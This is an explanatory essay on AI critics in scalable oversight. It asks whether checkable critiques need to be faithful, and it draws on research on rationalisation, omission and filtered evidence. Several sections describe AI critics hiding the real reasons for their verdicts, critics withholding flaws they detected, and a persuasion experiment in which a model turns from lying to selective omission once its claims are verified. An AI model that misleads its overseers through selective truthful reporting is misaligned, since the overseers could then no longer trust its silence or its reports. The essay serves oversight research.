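# Does AI oversight need faithful critiques if every cited flaw can be checked?

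## What a critique is, and the ways it can fail to be faithful

An AI critic is a language model asked to find flaws in an answer. The answer may be a program, a proof, a summary or an essay, written by a person, another model or the critic itself. The critic usually returns a verdict and a critique. The verdict is an overall judgement, such as a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. The critique is a written statement of one or more flaws, and a person or a tool can then check whether those flaws exist. Critics are part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

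Part of the motive comes from training, because developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and people who rate a long answer miss things. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI gave the examples of bugs in a codebase and factual errors in a long essay, and worried that models would learn to write answers that look good to raters but contain errors the raters systematically overlook. People miss flaws even in fairly easy material. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write summaries that each hid a deliberate flaw, then asked others to find it. Unaided readers found the flaw 27% of the time, and readers who also saw up to eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time. Code is harder to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024)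 paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review programs with planted bugs. The contractors took around fifty minutes per program and still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT, a critic OpenAI built from GPT-4.

Since then, the volume of AI-written work has also become a problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One mathematician told reporters that even going through the list of abstracts was overwhelming. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, complain that releases on this scale demand more attention than people have. In software, *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human reviewers cannot keep pace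 with code-writing agents, so agents should do the reviewing.

Critics can help here because checking a named flaw usually takes less work than finding it. Finding one wrong sign in 722 manuscripts is an enormous job, but a mathematician who knows which line to look at can check it quickly. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, draw the same contrast between certifying a whole 50-page proof and checking whether one step follows from the previous one. But Saunders and colleagues note that a criticism of a plan for dealing with climate change may depend on economic questions that are no easier to judge than the plan.

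### Validity, faithfulness and completeness

Suppose a coding model writes a patch, a small change to an existing program, for a company's payroll system. The patch adds a button that exports one month's pay records to a file, but it has two flaws. The export stops a day early, so January's file ends on the 30th. The new code also never checks whether the person pressing the button has permission to see the records, so any employee can download everyone's salary.

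A critic rejects the patch because it lacks a permission check, but the critique mentions only the date error. A developer runs a test and confirms that the January file ends on the 30th. The coding model corrects the date, the developer sees that the stated objection no longer applies, and the patch goes live still lacking the permission check.

This critique is valid. A critique is valid when the flaws it cites are really in the answer, and people can establish that by an independent check, a test that does not rely on trusting the critic. Running the code is one such test and reading a quoted passage is another. Marro and colleagues give a formal version. In their scheme a critique consists of a claim and a witness *w*, a piece of evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. A verifier with a limited budget *B* of effort examines the witness against the question *q* and the answer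 *a*:

Check(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

Under one definition, a critique is valid if the verifier returns "upheld". The verifier must be sound, meaning that it never upholds a bad witness. This definition is a little narrower than the everyday sense of "valid", because a critique that cites a real flaw can come back "unresolved" when the budget runs out.

A critique is faithful when it states the reasons that produced the critic's verdict, and the payroll critique does not. The idea comes from research on explaining AI decisions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They argued that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because a reader who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need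 one. Researchers have to intervene instead, for example by repairing only the date in the payroll patch and asking for a new verdict, then repairing only the permission check and asking again. If the critic still rejects the patch after the first repair but accepts it after the second, the permission check was the reason.

In practice, a verdict can rest mostly on one flaw and slightly on another, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to measure faithfulness in degrees and thought they would probably never find a strictly faithful explanation. Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes this to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, such as which comparisons between cases should count.

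A critique is complete when it names every serious flaw that the critic detected. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to rate a similar property, whether a critique was "comprehensive", meaning that it left out no clear and severe issue. Comprehensiveness depends on what is wrong with the program, so a reviewer who knows about a planted bug can check whether the critique mentions it. Completeness is much harder to check because it depends on what the critic detected. If a weak critic never detects the permission hole and writes only about the date, its critique is complete but not comprehensive.

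Most combinations of the three properties are possible. A critic might misread the payroll code, conclude that the export crashes in a month without records, and reject the patch for that reason. If it says so, its critique is faithful but invalid. Another critic might reject the patch only because a note described the patch's author as a trainee, then list both real flaws in a critique that is valid and complete but unfaithful.

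Researchers often call an unfaithful critique of this sort rationalised, meaning that the critic wrote it to fit a verdict reached on other grounds. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) studies the effect in AI judges by adding irrelevant cues, such as signs of confidence, to otherwise identical texts and measuring how much the decisions and the written reasons change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses "rationalisation" more narrowly, only for explanations that support a wrong verdict. In the broader sense, a rationalised critique can be valid, as the one about the date error is.

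### Four failures, and which of them a check exposes

1. The critic cites a fabricated flaw. Suppose the critique had claimed that the export crashes in a month without records, when it does not. The developer runs that case, nothing crashes, and the claim fails. McAleese and colleagues call such inventions hallucinated bugs and found more of them in longer critiques. An independent check exposes this failure, provided that somebody carries it out competently.

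2. The critic cites a true flaw that was not its reason. The date error is an example. The test confirms it, and would confirm it just the same if the date had been the critic's whole reason for rejecting the patch. The formula above makes this plain: the check takes in the witness, the question, the answer and the budget, and nothing about how the critic arrived at its verdict.

3. The critic is silent about the reason for its verdict. In the payroll patch the unstated reason is a flaw, but it need not be. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached made-up labels to pairs of answers, dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions the swap moved the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 30 percentage points, and its written reasons never mentioned the dates. Checking the reasons that the model did give would not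 have uncovered the influence of the labels.

4. The critic is silent about a flaw it detected and withheld. Here it makes no difference whether the flaw affected the verdict. Imagine a critic that registers the permission hole, rejects the patch purely because of the date error, and reports the date error. Its critique is valid and faithful, yet the hole stays out of sight. A worse variant accepts the patch with a friendly note about the date. A check of the date error exposes neither.

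The last three failures occur together in the original story, which makes them easy to confuse, but they require different evidence. To show that a cited flaw was not the reason for the verdict, or that the real reason went unstated, researchers have to find out what affects the verdict. To show that a critic withheld a flaw, they need evidence that the critic had detected it.

Checking what a critique cites can catch only the fabricated flaw. According to Marro and colleagues, a confirmed flaw establishes that an answer is wrong, while the absence of one establishes only that the answer survived scrutiny. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate a similar one-sidedness with a maze. If an AI adviser draws a legal path to the exit, anyone can follow it and see that the maze has a solution. If the drawn path runs through a wall, a legal path may still exist elsewhere.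 A developer could find the permission hole by reading the whole patch, or a second critic could name it, perhaps in a debate where two models argue opposite sides before a judge. But both require searching the patch again, which is the work the critic was supposed to save.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study with expert developers that offers suggestive evidence on how often critics produce the payroll pattern. Model-written code reviews redirected the developers' attention and led them to find more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. This result is consistent with a critic that mentions dates and omits permissions, but it is equally consistent with one that withheld nothing because it never noticed the serious problems.

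### Inability and unwillingness

A critic may leave out a flaw it has detected because it cannot put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a person who can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggles to explain why a photograph does not show a dog. They suggest that a model judging summaries might similarly recognise a writer's style, and have learned that this writer's summaries tend to contain mistakes, without identifying any mistake in the summary at hand. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has to defend its guess at the next word of a document. The guess may draw on many statistical patterns that the model cannot explain, so a less accurate guess might be easier to defend. In the same way, a critic might correctly reject the payroll patch because it resembles insecure code from the critic's training data, but be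 unable to point to a faulty line.

A critic may also be able to state the flaw but not do so. This can be called "unwillingness", though it need not imply a motive. The omission could result from training that rewarded short or agreeable critiques, from an instruction to comment only on dates, or from a model's effort to get the patch accepted. Human advisers behave this way when they have an incentive to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, before a judge who could ask questions. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

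A critic that knows of a flaw but can't describe it looks the same from outside as one that could describe it but doesn't. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its models knew about some problems they "can't or don't articulate", which leaves the cause open. The usual measurement, the discrimination-critique gap, also leaves it open. This gap is the amount by which a model's ability to tell good answers from bad exceeds its ability to say what is wrong with the bad ones. One could ask the critic directly whether the payroll patch checks permissions. A correct answer would show that it can at least describe the flaw. But the question also points to the flaw, so the critic may have found it only on being asked.

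### The question and the two answers

The dispute is whether AI oversight needs faithful critiques if people or tools can check every flaw that a critic cites. One answer is no, because a flaw that passes the check is real whatever led the critic to cite it. Fok and Weld take a similar position on AI advice in general. They argue that, for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person verify the recommendation. The opposing answer is that a check tests only what the critic wrote down, so a critique can pass every check and still omit the flaw that influenced the critic's verdict, or one that the critic detected and withheld.

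## The case that a checked flaw is enough

Designers have attached explanations to AI recommendations in the hope that a person and an AI system would decide better together than either could alone, but in most experiments the explanations did not help. In a 2023 paper, revised in 2024, Fok and Weld argue that this is because an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify that the recommendation is correct. An account of how the AI system arrived at the recommendation usually doesn't do that, even when the account is true.

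Their case for tolerating unfaithful explanations starts with how people reason. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people often solve a problem by fast intuition and then justify the answer with slower, deliberate reasoning. One might call the justification unfaithful because it is not how they found the answer, but a listener can still use it to verify the answer. A senior developer might dislike the payroll patch at first glance because the code looks careless, and only then look for something to object to. If she reports the date error, her colleagues can still confirm it with a test.

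Faithful explanations can be useless for verification. Fok and Weld mention a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights would show how the model decided, but nobody could use them to check whether the decision was right. They also describe a model that labels a film review positive and highlights the words about the special effects. Those words may well have led to the label, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, so a reader who checks only the highlights will accept a wrong answer. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify the answer.

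An example they give for another purpose shows how little trust this approach requires. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI adviser is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether it is right. They accept the advice when it is right and otherwise classify the image themselves. Avery's expected accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. These figures don't account for the time they spend checking.

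Fok and Weld limit their claim to a single isolated decision. They concede that faithful explanations may help a person better understand an AI system's capabilities over time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) later measured something close to this benefit in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make binary judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. Other models then predicted each model's answer in a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors.

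But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

A team that runs the same critic on every patch would benefit from explanations that predict the critic's behaviour, because the team would learn what it tends to react to and where it needs watching. But this doesn't weaken the narrower claim about a confirmed bug. People could test GPT-5.2's stated principle only by testing the model itself, whereas a developer can test a claim about January's file without knowing anything about the critic.

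### The argument in steps

Applied to critiques, the argument runs as follows.

1. A flaw is a property of the answer. Whether the export drops 31 January depends on the code.
2. An independent check examines the answer and the evidence that the critic cites. It would give the same result if the critic had cited the flaw for another reason.
3. If the check is decisive, a flaw that passes it is real.
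4. So once the developer has confirmed the flaw, learning why the critic cited it should not change the developer's confidence that the flaw exists.
5. What to do about the flaw depends on whether it exists and how much harm it does, and the critic's reasons affect neither.
6. For the purpose of finding and repairing that flaw, then, it does not matter whether the critique was faithful.

The fourth step is an instance of what probability theorists call screening off. One fact screens off another when someone who knows the first learns nothing more from the second about the question at hand. A forecast of rain is a reason to expect a wet pavement, but a person who is already looking at the pavement learns nothing more about it from the forecast. Let *F* mean that the flaw is real, *C* that the check confirmed it, and *R* whatever there is to know about why the critic cited it. The condition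 is then

P(*F* | *C*, *R*) = P(*F* | *C*)

If the check never confirms a flaw that isn't there, both sides equal 1 and the condition holds exactly. With a fallible check it holds only approximately. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a confirmed flaw is real:

P(*F* | *C*, *R*) / P(not *F* | *C*, *R*) = [P(*C* | *F*) / P(*C* | not *F*)] × [P(*F* | *R*) / P(not *F* | *R*)]

The first bracket measures the strength of the check, and the critic's reasons enter only through the second. Suppose that one critic reports the flaws that moved its verdict, and half of the flaws it cites turn out to be real. Another makes up its mind first and then writes objections to fit, and only a tenth of its cited flaws are real. Suppose also that the check confirms 90% of real flaws. The probability that a confirmed flaw is real then depends on how often the check confirms a flaw that does not exist:

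| False confirmations | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 33% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

When the check is sloppy, the developer has good reason to care which critic wrote the objection, but the difference between critics almost disappears as the check improves. The formula also assumes that the critic's reasons affect the check only through whether the flaw is real. This assumption is safe when the check consists of running the export, but less safe when the check is a tired reader's opinion, because a critic could choose false claims that readers tend to believe.

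### Judging a claim by its origin

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when that origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a senator who explains her reasons for redrawing some electoral boundaries. A listener dismisses those reasons after learning that the idea came to her in a dream. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) explains that if a cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, even if a blow to the head caused the belief.

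Klement is mainly interested, however, in cases where a belief's origin does matter. A belief that came from looking at the cat in good light is probably true, because beliefs formed that way usually are. The inference from a bad origin to a false belief is weaker. If somebody consulted a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, its answer is not evidence either way. A belief's origin counts against it only if the source is wrong more often than chance, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

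In code review, then, the critic's record matters before anyone runs a test. If a critic has raised forty false alarms this week, a busy developer may reasonably leave its next objection until last. Once the test has failed on January's file, the developer can ignore the record. Someone who still doubted the date error because the critic's real objection was that the author is a trainee would be making the same mistake as the listener made about the senator.

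Human groups seem to manage well with reasons of doubtful origin. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that people reason mainly to persuade others and to assess what others tell them. People tend to rationalise conclusions they have already reached by intuition, and they look for support much more readily than for objections. That would make individual reasoning unreliable. But people are much better at evaluating other people's arguments, so discussion can filter out bad reasons that the people who gave them would have kept.

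The evidence includes experiments with the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of several cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% of people solve it alone, but in groups the figure reached 80%. According to Mercier and Sperber, the transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only after the arguments had thoroughly convinced them, rather than deferring to the cleverest member. Sometimes nobody had the right answer at the start, and the group assembled it from the correct parts of several wrong ones.

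This is good evidence that listeners can benefit from arguments without knowing how the speakers first reached their conclusions. But it comes from puzzles with demonstrable answers and from listeners who were willing to disagree. Mercier and Sperber add that when everyone in a group already agrees, nobody tests the arguments and the members grow more confident. Fok and Weld draw on the same line of research and list four conditions under which one member can convince the rest of a solution. The members need a shared system of language or mathematics, enough information to solve the problem, and enough knowledge to recognise a solution. The member with the right answer also needs the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. A critic that keeps quiet about the permission hole fails the last of these conditions, however good the listeners are.

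Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend a related view about the text that reasoning models produce before they answer. They object to treating this text as showing how the model reached its answer. In the approach they describe, a model proposes candidate solutions and an external verifier tests them, so the guarantee comes from the verifier. Their objection concerns the unfiltered text before an answer, and they explicitly set aside explanations written afterwards, a category that includes most critiques. They do remark that people explain themselves afterwards to teach or convince, and that these explanations may reveal little about the original thinking.

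### Witnesses that anyone can check

Computer scientists have long worked with results from sources they do not trust. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not prime and gives the factors 83 and 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying them, and it does not matter whether the program found them by a clever method or by luck. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes programs that supply this kind of evidence, called a witness, with every output. If a separate checker accepts the witness, the user can be confident that no bug has corrupted the output. Users must then trust the checker instead of the program, so the framework includes a method for proving that the checker is correct.

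Saunders and colleagues extend this idea to critiques using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They compare a person to a computer with a modest time limit and an AI model to one with no limit, and ask which problems the person could solve with the model's help. A model that learns only by imitating people can solve only what people can already solve, but if people judge its answers, it can also learn to solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to recognise. These problems form the class NP, in which every "yes" answer has a witness that can be checked quickly.

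Critiques extend the reach by one more level. Let *H*(*q*, *a*, *c*) equal 1 if a person, shown question *q*, answer *a* and critique *c*, recognises *c* as a valid objection, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find an answer that survives every critique:

there is an *a* such that, for every *c*, *H*(*q*, *a*, *c*) = 0

The person only has to compute *H*, one critique at a time, and never has to solve *q* or judge *a* unaided. *H* has no input for how the critic came up with *c*. This is the complexity theorist's version of step 2.

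The condition "for every *c*" is harder to meet because nobody can go through all possible critiques. In practice, a critic searches for the best one, and the person accepts the answer if that critique fails. *H* can be used to check the critique that the critic produced, but not whether the search missed a better one. Saunders and colleagues note that a single "prover", the party that supplies the evidence, can use deceptive strategies that cross-checking against a second prover can prevent. The analogy therefore gives much stronger support for rejecting an answer than for accepting one.

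*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows what a verifier can establish with the help of a single untrusted prover. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and, if the prover's claim is false, rejects it with high probability. Some of these protocols work even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, so the verifier need not assume anything about the prover's motives. The analogy with AI oversight is limited because the classical results concern fully specified computations, whereas some steps in oversight depend on human judgement. The paper models that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing its workings. Earlier work cited in the paper proves that no efficient method of this kind can cover every computation with an oracle. If the outcome depends on every one of a great many human judgements,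 the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for robust computations, meaning those whose outcome stays the same even if up to a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. The verifier can then check only a sample of the judgements, and the sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. A contract might be robust if a few badly worded clauses would not change its overall rating. The payroll patch is not robust, because a single mistaken judgement about the permission check makes an unsafe patch look safe. That makes it hard to establish that the whole patch is sound, but the developer needs only one test to confirm the date error.

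### A vulnerability that no labeller knew of

So far the argument is only that unfaithful critiques do no harm once someone has checked them. Saunders and colleagues add a reason to think that training a critic on checkable claims could achieve something that training it to give correct verdicts could not. They label this part of their discussion highly speculative.

Suppose the hole in the payroll patch is a common type of security vulnerability that no human has noticed. A company trains a model to give verdicts by showing it thousands of programs that specialists have labelled safe or unsafe. The specialists label programs with this hole as safe because they don't know about it, and the model learns to do the same. More labels of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

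Now suppose the company instead trains a critic on whether a specialist who reads the critique would confirm its claims. A critic might write that an ordinary employee can log in, press the export button and open everyone's salaries. The specialist had never thought of this, but can try it in a few minutes without knowing how the critic found the flaw. So the critic can earn credit for a flaw that was missing from all the labels, and the training signal can go beyond what the specialists knew when they started.

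Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a model might detect vulnerabilities it cannot explain to people, and that correct labels would be better if anyone could supply them. Their own data were also discouraging. They compared two ways of picking the honest summary from a pair in which the other was deliberately misleading. The first used a model's direct estimate of whether a summary contained flaws. The second generated several critiques of each summary and used the highest helpfulness score that a model gave any of them. Generating more critiques improved the second method, but it never caught up with the first and seemed to be levelling off below it.

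People can label flaws in summaries reasonably well without help, so this did not test a case like the undiscovered vulnerability. Saunders and colleagues also suspected that their helpfulness score favoured nit-picking over serious objections. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of checkable claims will appear mainly where direct labels are bad.

### Four premises

The argument is sound for the date error. It applies to AI oversight in general only if four premises are true, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

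1. The check is independent and decisive. Asking the critic whether it is sure does not qualify, and neither does a reader's feeling that the critique is convincing. Whether people can carry out such checks on difficult material is a matter for experiment.

2. Only checked flaws enter the decision. Suppose the company automatically sends back any patch that the critic scores below 5 out of 10, while a developer checks only the written comments. If the critic marked the patch down because the author was a trainee, that prejudice now affects the outcome through the score, even though every comment passes its test.

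3. The goal is to find flaws, and nobody is using the critique to clear the answer. The confirmed date error is a sufficient reason to send the patch back, but correcting it is no reason to release the patch.

4. Nobody infers anything from the critic's silence. A developer may want only a list of bugs, as the third premise requires, and still skip the access-control code because the critic raised no objection to it. The critique is then serving as filtered evidence, true statements selected by someone who has seen more than they report, and what the developer can conclude from it depends on how the critic made the selection. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) draws a similar line for judges who listen to two opposing debaters. In the worst case, a judge can decide only when one side has positively proved its point. Treating the lack of a refutation as proof would let judges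 settle more questions, but it requires skilled debaters and a judge who knows how skilled they are.

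## The case that checking cannot reveal what was left out

One test is enough to tell whether the developer should correct the date in the payroll patch. But deciding whether to release the patch requires knowing if anything else is seriously wrong with it, and proving that nothing is means ruling out every other way it could go wrong.

Occasionally a tool can show whether a critique missed a flaw. The proof checker Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. But an overseer with such a tool has little need for a critic. In most of the work that critics review, an overseer approves an answer partly because the critic raised no further objections, and the absence of an objection gives the overseer no claim to check.

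A second reviewer could look for what the critique left out, but this is hard for AI models. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They built pairs of notes that differed by one error, which was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%.

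The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. Finding flaws that a critique omits is probably harder, because the judges had a transcript containing the missing facts, but nobody has a list of what is wrong with the payroll patch. People may not share the judges' particular difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

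### What silence is worth

Three quantities determine how far an overseer can rely on a critic's silence: the share of answers that contain a serious flaw (*p*), the chance that the critic detects the flaw (*d*), and the chance that it reports a flaw it has detected (*r*). For simplicity, suppose that each flawed answer has one serious flaw, that checks eliminate every false accusation, and that the overseer approves any answer on which the critic reports nothing.

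A flawed answer gets through if the critic misses the flaw, which has probability 1 − *d*, or detects it and withholds it, which has probability *d*(1 − *r*). These add up to 1 − *dr*. All the sound answers get through as well, so the chance that an approved answer is flawed is

P(flawed | silence) = *p*(1 − *dr*) / [*p*(1 − *dr*) + 1 − *p*]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and the critic detects 90% of the flaws. If it reports everything it detects, it cites 270 flaws and the overseer approves the other 730 answers, of which 30 (4%) are flawed. If it withholds half, it cites 135 flaws and the overseer approves 865 answers, of which 165 (19%) are flawed.

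Both critics cite only real flaws, so the overseer cannot tell them apart by checking citations. Counting the citations doesn't help either, unless the overseer already knows how many answers are flawed. An overseer who trusts the withholding critic to report every flaw it finds would infer from 135 reports and a 90% detection rate that 150 answers are flawed, which leaves 15 among the 865 unreported answers. The overseer would then put the risk that an unreported answer is flawed at under 2%, when the true risk is eleven times as high.

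A better critic does not necessarily solve the problem. With 300 flawed answers in 1,000, the share of approved answers that are flawed changes as follows:

| Flaws the critic detects | It reports all of them | It reports half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 24% |
| 90% | 4% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 18% |

As detection improves, a forthcoming critic's silence becomes excellent evidence that an answer is sound, but a withholding critic's silence becomes barely better evidence. The formula depends only on the product *dr*, so a critic that detects every flaw and reports half of them lets through as many as one that detects half and reports them all. An overseer who later counts the flaws that got through therefore cannot tell which kind of critic was responsible. To distinguish them, researchers need evidence about what the critic detected, and some have tried to measure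 it.

The payroll critic was not silent, since it reported the date error, but the same reasoning applies to what remains after the repair. Here *p* is the share of such patches that have a further serious flaw. The rate *r* must cover only serious flaws, because a critic that reports every typo and few security holes will have a high reporting rate overall, and the developer could learn nothing useful about permissions from that rate.

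Strictly speaking, *r* measures completeness rather than faithfulness. A faithful critique would report the flaws that affected the critic's verdict, which are likely to include some of the worst. But someone who treats the absence of a criticism as evidence that there is no flaw also needs the critic to report any other flaws it detected.

### True statements from a selective speaker

A critic can also mislead through what it does report. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but does not require him to tell everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. This and every other sign he mentions are valid evidence. Yet if he has enough signs to choose from, he can make a buyer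 who takes each one at face value believe whatever he wants the buyer to believe.

Yudkowsky's solution is for the buyer to consider both the fact and the speaker's decision to mention it. He illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors to try to find the room with the money. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The contestant's best choice now depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the empty room looks the same under every rule. If the host always opens a door that he knows leads to an empty room, the contestant should switch to door 3. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the room with the money, the contestant should keep door 1.

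Zack Davis works through a numerical version in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. If the reporter would have described those three flips however they landed, the odds are

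2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 in favour of heads,

or a probability of 89%. But if the reporter mentions every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each of those halves the odds, which gives

2³ × (1/2)⁷ = 1/16,

or 16 to 1 against. The probability that the coin favours heads is then about 6%.

A listener who knows how a reporter selects facts gets the right answer, but one who is wrong about this can be badly misled, and a selective reporter has more to choose from when there are more facts. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it will produce about 100 tails, and reporting only those is enough to convince a trusting listener that the coin strongly favours tails.

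A listener who is unsure of the reporter's rule for choosing which flips to mention also learns little. Suppose the listener to the ten-flip report thinks it equally likely that the reporter chose three flips at random before seeing any results and that the reporter mentions all the heads and nothing else. Three true and relevant facts then raise the listener's probability that the coin favours heads from 50% to only 51%, or odds of about 1.05 to 1.

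An AI critic's rule for which flaws to report is much harder to determine than a choice between two possibilities, because it comes from training and nobody has written it down. In the worst case, working out why a speaker chose to say one thing requires predicting everything else the speaker would say. An overseer who could predict all of a critic's remarks about a patch, including those about flaws the overseer had never noticed, would not need the critic.

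An overseer can still learn from a selective critic. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because somebody selected it, since a blue stamp is still evidence. The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that it is often difficult to make a convincing case for something false, so a convincing case is some reason to believe its conclusion, even if the arguer would have tried to defend it regardless.

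The silence formula supports this reply. If the critic withholds half of the flaws it detects, its silence still lowers the estimated chance that an answer is flawed from 30% to 19%. The estimate stays at 30% only if the critic never reports anything. The overseer's mistake is to treat the 19% chance as 4%, which would be correct if the critic reported every flaw it detected.

### What happens when lying stops working

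Checking can also change what a speaker does. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play a persuasion game. A sender sees the hidden attributes of something, such as a used car, and describes it to a receiver, which estimates those attributes. The sender's score depends partly on getting the receiver to overestimate some of them.

The researchers varied how much the receiver could check, using xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated freely. When the receiver automatically learned the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, most of the invention stopped, but the sender began to mention only the favourable attributes.

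The receiver's estimates were still most accurate when it could check everything the sender mentioned. The sender also had an explicit incentive to persuade, which a critic may lack. But the experiment shows that a model with such an incentive can switch from lying to omission without anyone teaching it to. The two behaviours also appear to be separable inside a language model. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers steered a model's internal activity to encourage or suppress either outright falsehoods or the omission of key information. Training a critic until its citations are always true may therefore do little about what it leaves out.

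### A listener who assumes the worst

One possible defence, which economists have studied, is to treat silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples after the sale and hold him to what he said.

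If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by promising at least three. If he promises at least six, they should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have promised at least seven. A seller who knows that buyers will assume the smallest number his promise allows does best to state the true number.

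Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclose their grades, the others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by disclosing too. The remaining students then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 have a reason to disclose, and so on down to the bottom.

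Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to do without faithful critiques, because the buyer needs only verifiable statements and suspicion to get the whole truth from a salesman who cares only about his commission.

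The result needs strong assumptions, however. Milgrom points out that his buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts about the product. He says one could drop this assumption by making the amount of data the salesman holds random and unverifiable, but he does not pursue it. He does examine the case where the buyer has room for only some of the data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the most favourable pieces that fit, and the buyer infers only that the rest are no better than the worst of those. By analogy, a critic that wants a patch accepted and has room for three comments will mention the three mildest flaws.

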